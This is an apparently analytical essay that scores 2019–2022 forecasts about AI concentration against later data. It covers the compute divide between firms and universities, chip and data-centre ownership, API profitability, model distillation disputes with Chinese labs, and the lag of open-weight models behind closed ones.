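Webb's list failed as a forecast of who would train frontier models. Two of the three strongest developers are not on it, and most of the companies on it are not close to the front. A "no change" forecast in 2019 would have named much the same firms and failed too, although a forecaster who took GPT-2 seriously would have included OpenAI. The list was partly right about who would supply the inputs. Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply much of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic need, and Alibaba has some of the same role in China. The other five companies do not, and the list omits Nvidia, which sells most of the chips.

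Webb's forecast was right about the number of firms. Three developers lead, six were nearly level in the users' ranking of March 2026, and the wider group has about ten members, or eleven with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. All but Mistral are American or Chinese, so Webb was also right about the two countries. She deserves limited credit, though, because a forecast of no change would have done as well on both counts.

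## The compute divide, 2019 to 2022

In September 2019, Steve Lohr of the New York Times reported that university researchers were worried about their lack of computing power, in an article reprinted by the Las Vegas Sun (2019). They told him that pioneering AI research could become "a field of haves and have-nots", with the haves being mainly a few big technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, and university labs being the have-nots.

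The worry rested on how fast training compute was growing. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research lab, estimated that the computing power needed to lead in tasks such as language understanding and game playing had grown 300,000-fold in six years. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars renting chips to win at one video game, Dota 2. John Platt of Google, whom Lohr also interviewed, was more optimistic. He pointed to EfficientNets, a new family of much smaller and faster models, and said Google wanted as many people as possible to be able to train them.

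### Measuring the divide

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, coined the term "compute divide" for the unequal access to computing power between large firms and non-elite universities. They looked for evidence of it in 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences, ten on AI and 47 on other subjects, such as software engineering.

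Ahmed and Wahed needed to estimate what would have happened at the AI conferences without deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Comparing paper counts before and after AI took off would not have been enough, because companies might have been publishing more in every branch of computer science. The two researchers used the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs competed to recognise objects in photographs, as the turning point. The winner was AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for video games. Few researchers expected it to win, so firms and universities could not have adjusted their publishing in advance.

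Their method, the generalised synthetic control, uses the 47 other conferences to build an artificial comparison for each AI conference. It assumes that without the 2012 shock the number of papers Y from a group, such as large technology firms, at one conference in one year would have been roughly

Y = βx + λf + α + η,

- where x is the total number of papers at the conference that year and β is the group's typical share of an extra paper,
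- f is a hidden trend common to all the conferences, and λ is how strongly this conference follows it (there can be several such trends),
- α is a constant for the conference and η is a constant for the year.

The software estimates the hidden trends from the conferences that deep learning did not affect. It then calculates how closely each AI conference followed those trends before 2012 and projects its number of papers forward. The estimated effect is the actual number minus the projected number, averaged over the AI conferences and the years from 2012.

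| Group | Extra papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 technology firms in the Fortune Global 500 | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (could be chance) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (could be chance) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

These are large effects. The 46 firms averaged only 23 papers a year per conference across the whole dataset, and by 2019 the estimated effect for them had reached about 180. To check the method, Ahmed and Wahed treated software engineering as if it were AI, and separately pretended that the shock had come in 2009. They found no effect in either case.

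But the study counted a paper once for each group with an author on it, so a paper by Google and Stanford counted for both. Most of the firms' gain came from such partnerships. Papers written jointly by firms and universities rose by about 41 per conference per year, while papers by firms alone rose by 8. When Ahmed and Wahed split the credit among authors, the technology firms' gain halved to 22, and every group of universities below the top 50 lost 6 to 12 papers.

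The evidence that computing power caused the divide is weaker than the evidence that the divide existed. Ahmed and Wahed tested for a causal link using OpenAI's estimate of the compute behind each year's best-known models. That figure is the same for every organisation in a given year, so it cannot separate the effect of computing power from that of anything else growing in AI at the time, such as salaries. They cite a finding that large firms hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. They also found that non-elite universities wrote less about GPUs and more about older methods, which fits their explanation but would also fit a shortage of specialists.

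### Two warnings and a forecast

Neither Lohr's article nor Ahmed and Wahed's paper contains a forecast that meets the scoring rules. Lohr's interviewees described a danger but made only conditional statements about the future. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, said society would suffer "if there are only a handful of places" at the cutting edge. Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington said universities would become less able to train computer scientists unless companies supported them more. Ahmed and Wahed wrote that high costs "could" raise barriers for start-ups and so insulate large companies from competition.

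The third text, by Ganguli and colleagues, does contain a forecast. In February 2022 they counted nine language models with 100 billion to 530 billion parameters that other developers had announced since GPT-3. They concluded that the next few years would bring "a proliferation of actors building ever-larger models". The same paper showed academia's share of compute-heavy results falling steadily, so it described a field with more companies and a shrinking role for universities.

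Anyone who read the two warnings and expected the trend to continue was forecasting that universities would drop out of frontier training and that a few big technology companies would dominate it and own the computing power. This forecast is worth scoring because so many people shared the worry, but Lohr, Ahmed and Wahed deserve neither credit nor blame for it.

### Universities at the frontier

Ganguli and colleagues classified each large training run by its first author's employer, and counted people who worked for both a university and a company as industry. They warned that their data were incomplete. The newer figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* use a different measure, Epoch AI's list of notable models. Epoch AI's staff choose models that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or were widely cited. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, companies produced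 87 on their own, companies and universities produced five together, and universities produced one.

The gap is just as clear over the longer period from 2014 to 2025, when Google produced 191 notable models and the most prolific universities, Stanford and Tsinghua, produced 26 each. A list of notable models favours large ones, so it understates what universities do in the rest of AI research. But universities now train almost no frontier models.

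Lazowska's concern about training new researchers looks less justified so far. According to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the new graduates went into academia rather than industry.

### The price of the largest runs

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,700 times as much as GPT-3's. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million, about a hundred times the estimate for GPT-3, although the two figures are only roughly comparable because the GPT-3 figure is a rental price. The cost rose far less than the compute because each operation became about 15 times cheaper.

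Training compute grew more slowly than people expected in 2019 and 2020. Ahmed and Wahed cited OpenAI's finding that it was doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Over five years, the first rate would multiply compute by about 200,000 and the second by about 3,000.

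A university could not have afforded to train either AlphaGo Zero or Grok 4. Ahmed and Wahed compared the estimated $35 million cost of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, with the $90 million annual budget of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics lab. Training Grok 4 would have used up more than five years of that budget.

Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a frontier model cost between $1 million and $10 million, while the Large Hadron Collider cost $5 billion to build. They argued that public science could afford models much larger than those at the frontier in 2022. That is still true of a single training run, but a frontier lab now needs far more computing than one run uses. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, ten times what the collider cost to build.

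Training costs are likely to keep rising. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) projected in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the largest models would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, double the known record. The true record may already be higher, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their largest models or how long they took to train.

It is less clear how much a developer saves by copying methods that worked for others. If it needs fewer experiments, it should use a larger share of its research computing for the final training run. Epoch AI tested this with the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu). MiniMax fitted the pattern and Z.ai did not, and Epoch AI called the evidence inconclusive.

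### Who owns the machines

AI chip manufacturing is much more concentrated than AI chip design. The AI Index reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures virtually every leading AI chip, including those designed by Nvidia and its rival AMD, so the HHI for manufacturing is close to its maximum of 10,000. Nvidia's designs account for more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Nvidia's share alone adds at least 60² = 3,600 to the HHI for design, twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

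Ownership of the installed chips is also concentrated, but less so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five include all four companies that Lohr named in 2019. Epoch AI's records are thin before 2023, so they are not enough to measure how far ownership has changed since 2019.

The HHI for ownership can be estimated roughly. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* gives Google about 25% of the total, and other Epoch AI estimates give Meta about 10%. That leaves 36% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If they held equal shares, the five companies would contribute

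25² + 10² + 3 × 12² = 625 + 100 + 432 = 1,157.

If the three were as unequal as possible without any overtaking Google, the figure would be about 1,470. The other 29% belongs to Chinese companies, smaller cloud firms and many others, and probably adds little to it. So AI chip ownership probably scores below 1,800, even though five firms hold most of the chips.

The labs that train the best models mostly rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip:

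| Lab | Computing power used (H100 equivalents) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five labs used about 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million that were probably running at the time, or 38%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest did other work, such as choosing what people see on Instagram. But OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two labs with a fifth of the world's computing power kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years.

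### Why models spread and machines do not

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so once someone publishes a good one, thousands of organisations can have it within a day. But they all need chips to run it, and each chip can do only a limited amount of work at a time. Very few companies know how to run the factories that make them.

Renting also makes it easier to develop models, though it doesn't make it easier to own the hardware. A training run accounts for only a small part of the hardware's purchase price, about a twentieth for GPT-4, so a lab that rents can leave someone else to buy the machines and keep them busy afterwards. Large owners are better at this because they have many customers and their own products to fill idle capacity. Renting is how Anthropic could reach the frontier while owning very little hardware.

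Falling costs do not necessarily weaken the owners either. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If a task needs a thirteenth of the computing power but people run 40 times as many tasks, the world needs about three times as many chips. Something like this seems to be happening, because the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 even as the supply of chips grew.

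According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud and internet companies spent $156.1 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026 and were on course for $770 billion over the year. Their purchases also matter to Nvidia, whose top four or five customers have supplied about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

### What narrows the divide

Ahmed and Wahed recommended public computing as a remedy, as did Ganguli and colleagues, and it has had some success. BigScience, an international group of researchers, used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a model of GPT-3's size, and published it in July 2022. According to the AI Index summary, state investment in AI supercomputers is rising. But BLOOM came two years after GPT-3, and no public programme spends nearly as much as the cloud companies. Giving researchers government credits to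 spend with Amazon or Microsoft widens access to computing, but also sends more business to the companies that already own most of it.

The market for rented computing has become more competitive. Lohr reported in 2019 that Microsoft would eventually become OpenAI's only source of computing, but OpenAI now also rents from Oracle, Amazon, Google and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Google, which owns more AI chips than anyone else, rents some computing from SpaceX. But Epoch AI still describes OpenAI and Anthropic as almost entirely dependent on the five largest owners of AI chips.

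Google's own chips, TPUs, are the strongest challenge to Nvidia. They provide about three-quarters of Google's computing power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of them in 2026. By the end of 2025, Amazon had installed its own Trainium chips, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, at a site in Indiana for Anthropic. These chips reduce dependence on Nvidia but give more power to two companies that were already on Lohr's list. Huawei's chips are a more independent alternative, and their share of the world total is small but growing. Estimates of computing power in China are uncertain, partly because Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips.

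Open-weight models matter more to universities than any of this, because they let researchers study and adapt a strong model without paying to train it. In early 2022, no language model that anyone could download for free had more than 20 billion parameters, and academics could use bigger ones only through companies' APIs. By 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models.

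Some non-profit labs also still train models from scratch. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 Think has 32 billion parameters, while Grok 4 has an estimated 3 trillion. According to a chart in the AI Index, Olmo 3 scored 78.1% on a 2025 mathematics exam for American high-school students and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, so Olmo got three times as many questions wrong. The Index is therefore generous in calling the two models' results comparable on several tests. Still, Olmo's score is impressive for a much smaller model, and it suggests that careful choice of training data can make up for part of the gap in computing power.

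### Verdicts

The forecast by Ganguli and colleagues held for frontier training. Training compute kept rising, and eight of the ten leading developers of 2026 were not on their 2022 timeline of large models. They deserve some credit, since a forecast of no change would have missed the newcomers, but large-model development had already begun to spread when they wrote. They did not say which companies on the timeline would remain among the leaders, and only OpenAI and Google did.

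The broader expectation that the compute divide would continue was partly right about frontier training. It was right about universities, but their share was already falling, so extending the trend would have given the same answer. It was wrong that the big technology companies would have the field mainly to themselves. Of the three strongest developers, only Google is among the four companies Lohr named. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, reached that position using rented machines.

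The expectation that a few firms would control the inputs to AI held for chips. Both chip design and chip manufacture are far above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the threshold for high concentration. But a forecast of no change would have done as well, and the warnings were more about the owners of data centres than the makers of chips. Lohr's article does not mention Nvidia or TSMC. The expectation partly held for data centres and cloud capacity. All four companies Lohr named are among the five largest owners, and the combined share of those five has grown since 2024, but ownership is probably still spread too widely to pass the HHI threshold.

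## A few profitable models sold through APIs, 2020

Less than two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the blogger Hoagy (2020) argued in *Mega Models and the future direction of high-end machine learning systems* that the best models had become too big for most people to download and run. Hoagy expected their owners to keep them on their own machines and rent them out through APIs. Customers would also pay to have the last few layers of a model retrained on their own material. The owners would "use this income to finance greater size and training time", and a few very large models would dominate AI.

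Hoagy called this a "weakly-held prediction" and gave no probability. He thought a monopoly was unlikely because profits would attract rivals, governments would fund some of them for national security, and he had seen little evidence that firms could keep important breakthroughs secret. He expected "a handful of dominant players" backed by governments or the largest corporations. Part of the forecast came true in 2021, when OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3 (train it further on their own examples) through its API.

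In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Only Microsoft and OpenAI would be able to work with the model directly, and everyone else would have to use the API. Microsoft also promised to keep "democratizing" AI research. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objected in The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3*. He took democratization to mean that everyone can create AI systems, which requires access to models, algorithms, computing power and tools that non-specialists can use. Anyone could download earlier models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT. With GPT-3, OpenAI would be a gatekeeper that could set rules for its customers or cut them off.

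Riedl's essay gets no verdict because it warned about what could happen. Model owners have since used this power, however. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China, citing national security in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

Hoagy's forecast depends on three claims:

- Selling access through an API keeps a model's abilities in its owner's hands.
- Sales of access make a profit.
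- The profit buys a larger model, and so a growing lead.

### What leaves through an API

Hoagy expected size alone to keep models with their owners, but some owners chose to publish very large ones. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is now available with open weights. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters, 16 times as many as GPT-3. Few people can run it themselves, but a cloud company can host it for anyone.

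Distillation is a way to get at a model whose owner has published nothing. In the original technique, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token i the probability p(i) and the student gives it q(i), training reduces

−Σ p(i) log q(i),

a sum that is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 2%. The student learns the right answer, and also that Sydney is a more tempting mistake than Melbourne.

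An API customer usually sees only the word "Canberra". The student can still train on it by reducing −log q(Canberra), but each example carries less information. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open-weight model Olmo 3, explained in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original technique does not work through an API because the customer cannot see the probabilities it needs. People now mostly use "distillation" to mean training on another model's outputs.

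The most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the working that recent models write out before they answer. A trace shows the student how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself. Most American companies hide their models' traces, and Interconnects suggests that Google stopped showing Gemini's because it feared distillation. A developer can also have the stronger model mark a student's work or write exercises for it.

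Distillation gives a rival much less than copying the weights would. A copy of the weights has every ability of the original and is ready to run. A distiller gets only the abilities that its questions bring out, needs a good model of its own to start from, and has to pay for the extra training. The teacher model's owner can close the distiller's account but cannot remove the abilities the student model has already gained.

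### What distillation transfers

The early results were poor. Stanford's Alpaca (2023), a small Llama model trained on about 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, seemed impressive for a project that cost less than $600. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), from the University of California, Berkeley, then tested the idea by training models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT, but on tests of skills that the training examples did not cover, the imitations closed little or none of the gap. They had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and the paper concluded that developers would do better to improve the underlying models.

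DeepSeek provided a stronger test in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 along with smaller "student" models trained on R1's outputs. The students in this table started as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the percentage of questions each model got right on AIME and MATH, which are competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

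| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32-billion student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14-billion student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7-billion student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5-billion student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) as transfer to smaller models with "minimal performance loss". That is roughly true on MATH, where even the 7-billion-parameter student scores within five points of R1, but not on GPQA, where the smallest student scores only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

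Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the initial training compute needed to match the distilled models' GPQA scores several-fold, and the compute needed to match their MATH scores by a factor of hundreds or more. Its analyst became suspicious of relying on single tests because the two estimates differed so much. Broader comparisons suggest a smaller saving. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one of its methods, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved. When people compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, its smaller distilled version, they preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold but less than tenfold.

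Distillation also has weaknesses. Small students do poorly on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge, and some students do well on popular tests but worse in general use. Lambert notes that training on a particular teacher's outputs sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons researchers cannot easily predict.

The most important limit on distillation is that it cannot replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's outputs, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, so a developer that distils still needs many chips.

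### The accusations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models soon after R1 came out. In a February 2026 memo to a US House of Representatives committee, OpenAI described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

Later that month Anthropic publicly attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The exchanges focused on Claude's strengths, such as coding and using software tools, and came through about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

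In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of, in a letter seen by Reuters and described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The figure of 28.8 million exchanges for that campaign comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the think tank SCSP. The other figures come from Anthropic's September report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The figures cover different periods, so the last column gives a daily average.

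| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

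The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures cannot be added together. All the figures are Anthropic's counts of traffic it traced to each company, and outsiders cannot check them.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). At the end of the month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

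China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that the United States was applying a double standard. The ministry has a point about the technique, since Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate and says that leading labs routinely use it on their own models. Anthropic objects to the use of false accounts to distil a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

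Others have pointed out that American companies borrow as well. Fortune (2026) reported the accusations alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models. The Chinese companies released those models for anyone to use, though, so building on them is not the same as getting round a ban.

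### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

Anthropic claims that the Chinese labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The company has an interest in this claim being accepted, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and critics cite those advances as evidence that the limits do not work.

Lambert doubted in February that distillation was crucial. He said that 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model, but that MiniMax's and Moonshot's totals could help. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, those two totals would together come to 150–400 billion tokens, whereas a comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. His point about DeepSeek is weaker now, because Anthropic reported 12.1 million exchanges for two weeks in July, about 80 times the earlier total.

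The timing weakens the stronger claims about distillation. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, as SCSP reads it, the best American models led the best Chinese ones by about 26 points in September 2023 and only 3 points in January 2025. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025. American agencies say the distillation campaigns have been running since at least late 2024, when most of the narrowing had already happened. Undetected distillation may have started earlier, but the large campaigns of 2026 cannot explain progress made in 2024. SCSP cautions that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese engineers with real gains.

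In 2023, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance still became one of China's leading developers. If the report is right, distillation speeds up progress, but a company with enough money and chips can do without it.

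People also disagree about how much distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. In July 2026 it scored close to the American leaders on popular tests but did much worse on cybersecurity and mathematics, which The Decoder thinks could suggest distillation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, agrees that distillation clearly played a part but calls it "nothing close to the whole story", since K3's overall result was about what he would expect from a Chinese model of its size.

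Judging by this evidence, distillation has probably saved followers a good deal of compute, most of all in skills such as coding, but has not been the main reason they have kept up. New safeguards at Anthropic may provide a better test. In October 2026 the company reported that they had reduced the data available to distillers by 90–99%. If distillation is as important as the American agencies believe, Chinese models should fall further behind as the safeguards take effect. The result will be hard to interpret, because distillers can turn to other companies' models. Lambert thinks fully blocking distillation is close to impossible, and Uren (2026) is equally pessimistic in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

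Owners could keep their best models off their APIs, but they would lose the income that Hoagy's forecast depends on. Partial restrictions have not been enough to prevent distillation. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic discloses a distillation case involving its most powerful class of models, Fable and Mythos.

### Whether the models make a profit

Hoagy was right that people would pay for access. Anthropic alone took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Making a profit has been much harder. CNBC reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI also spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research, so the company would have come close to breaking even if it had stopped developing new models. The comparison is rough, because the loss was a forecast and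 the research spending is an outsider's estimate.

But a lab that stops developing models will soon have nothing special to sell. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month above its running costs, so it takes six months to pay for itself. If a free model of the same quality appears after four months and drives the price down to the running cost, the owner has earned $2 billion and never recovers the other $1 billion. In practice, many customers stay and the owner has usually released a better model by then, but the owner has to recover the cost of that model too.

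Firms behind the leaders also put downward pressure on prices. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

In April 2026 Epoch AI wrote that AI companies were not yet profitable, mainly because of research. The venture capitalist Tunguz later wrote that Anthropic was about to report its first profitable quarter. OpenAI was still losing money in the autumn. So at least one lab may have begun to fit Hoagy's description, but only about six years after he wrote it.

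### Who pays for the next model

The labs had no profits to reinvest, so investors paid for their growth. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, about three years of revenue at its second-quarter rate. Growing revenue helped indirectly by raising the price investors would pay, but they were buying a share of expected future profits.

This weakens Hoagy's argument that the leaders pull away because only they have the income to train larger models. A challenger can also raise money on its expected profits. According to Sacra, Moonshot raised $2 billion and then another $3.5 billion in 2026, and a further round in October reportedly valued it at $50 billion, about 50 times its annual revenue. The two earlier rounds raised more than five times that revenue.

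Challengers raise far less money than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Hoagy was right that money would buy scale, but scale has not given the leaders a growing lead. The best open-weight models are still only about four months behind the best closed ones.

Distillation is one reason, and another is that ideas spread, as Hoagy expected. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several labs built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Leading labs can copy ideas too, especially from open-weight models, so the spread of ideas alone does not close the gap, but it stops an early lead from growing automatically.

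The leaders could still increase their lead. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese firms can buy. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. The labs with the most computing power can also run more copies of their best models to do AI research, which would give them a self-reinforcing lead like the one Hoagy described, though by a different mechanism.

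### Verdicts

The claim that an API keeps a model's abilities with its owner was partly right. OpenAI and Anthropic still control the weights of their leading models, but rivals can learn a good deal from the models' outputs. Hoagy deserves some credit for anticipating this weakness, because he allowed for "a big step forward in model compression", and distilling a large model into a small one is a form of compression.

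The forecast that selling models would be profitable was also partly right. Sales were very large, but the leading labs lost money for most of the period.

The prediction that profits would fund a growing lead has been wrong so far. Investors paid for the larger models, and the leaders' advantage, measured in time, has not grown.

Hoagy's overall forecast of a handful of dominant players was right about sales, most of which go to a few American labs. It was partly right about frontier training, where the answer depends on how close to the best a model must be to count. It was wrong about access, because anyone can download models that are only months behind the best. He still did better than a forecast of no change, because only OpenAI had a model of GPT-3's size in July 2020 and he correctly expected others to follow.

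## The lasting gap between private and open models, 2021

In August 2021 more than a hundred people, most of them at Stanford University, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the long report that gave foundation models their name. Hoagy had written about what the owners of large models would do with them. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) also considered the people trying to build free alternatives, and doubted that they would keep up.

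Zanele Munyikwa, Mina Lee and Erik Brynjolfsson made the forecast in the part on economics. They observed that large companies had done most of the work at the frontier, which concentrated the ownership of data and models. They named as counterweights Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages; EleutherAI, a volunteer group; and Hugging Face, a company that hosts free models. But they thought the gap between industry's private models and those open to the community would probably "remain large", because foundation models depend on massive amounts of data and computing power.

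The gap was certainly large at the time. EleutherAI's biggest model, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as GPT-3.

### What the forecasts claimed

The Stanford forecast commits to an outcome, so it can be scored, but it gives no size or deadline for the gap. The gap could be measured in months, in the difference between what the two kinds of model can do on the same day, or in what customers will pay to avoid it. "Open to the community" is also ambiguous. Because the phrase comes straight after a list of grassroots projects, it could mean models that such groups train themselves, but it could also mean any model that people can download, whoever made it.

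Ben Dickson's *Don’t expect large language models like the next GPT to be democratized* (The Next Web, 2022) was more emphatic. It responded to OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3 that Meta had just announced as a way of democratizing access. Anyone could download the versions with up to 30 billion parameters, but Meta offered the full model only to researchers who applied, and for non-commercial use. Running the full model took 16 Nvidia processors, and Dickson estimated that a complete machine would cost about $400,000.

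Dickson concluded that larger models would "inevitably centralize power within the hands of a few wealthy companies", because small labs and independent researchers would find it even harder to work on them. He also forecast that customers would increasingly use ready-made services such as the GPT-3 API, and that more AI labs would have to partner with big technology companies to pay for their research.

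### How to time a gap

The gap in months is the easiest to measure, though there are several ways to do it. In 2026 researchers compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks (standard tests that give each model a score). They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time from when the first closed model crossed a threshold to when the first open-weight model did.

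OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to cross several benchmark thresholds. DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds when it came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later.

The same two models can determine the gap at several score thresholds. Suppose, with invented scores, that the best closed model on a test had 52% until o1-preview scored 73%, and that R1 was the next open model to improve on the open record, with 71%. If no open model had reached 55% before, R1 closes the gap at 55%, 60%, 65% and 70% at once, and the lag is the same each time. The researchers count this as one measurement. They also discard a measurement if a model that nobody tested would probably have crossed the threshold first.

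The 4.3-month gap opened in September 2024 and closed in January 2025, so it could be assigned to either date. The researchers use the closing date, so their lag is how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open model. It is often more interesting to ask when open models will match today's best closed model, but nobody can know until it happens. Using opening dates would also make the recent lag look too short, since the only recent gaps with a known length are the ones that closed quickly.

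### From two years to a few months

Open developers took about two years just to match GPT-3 in size. Epoch AI estimates that they took about 14 months to match GPT-4 on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 on the index in May 2024.

For later models, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index, a scale the testing company Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. He counted back from the day each model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high.

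| Closed model | Open-weight match | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | About 2 years | Size only |
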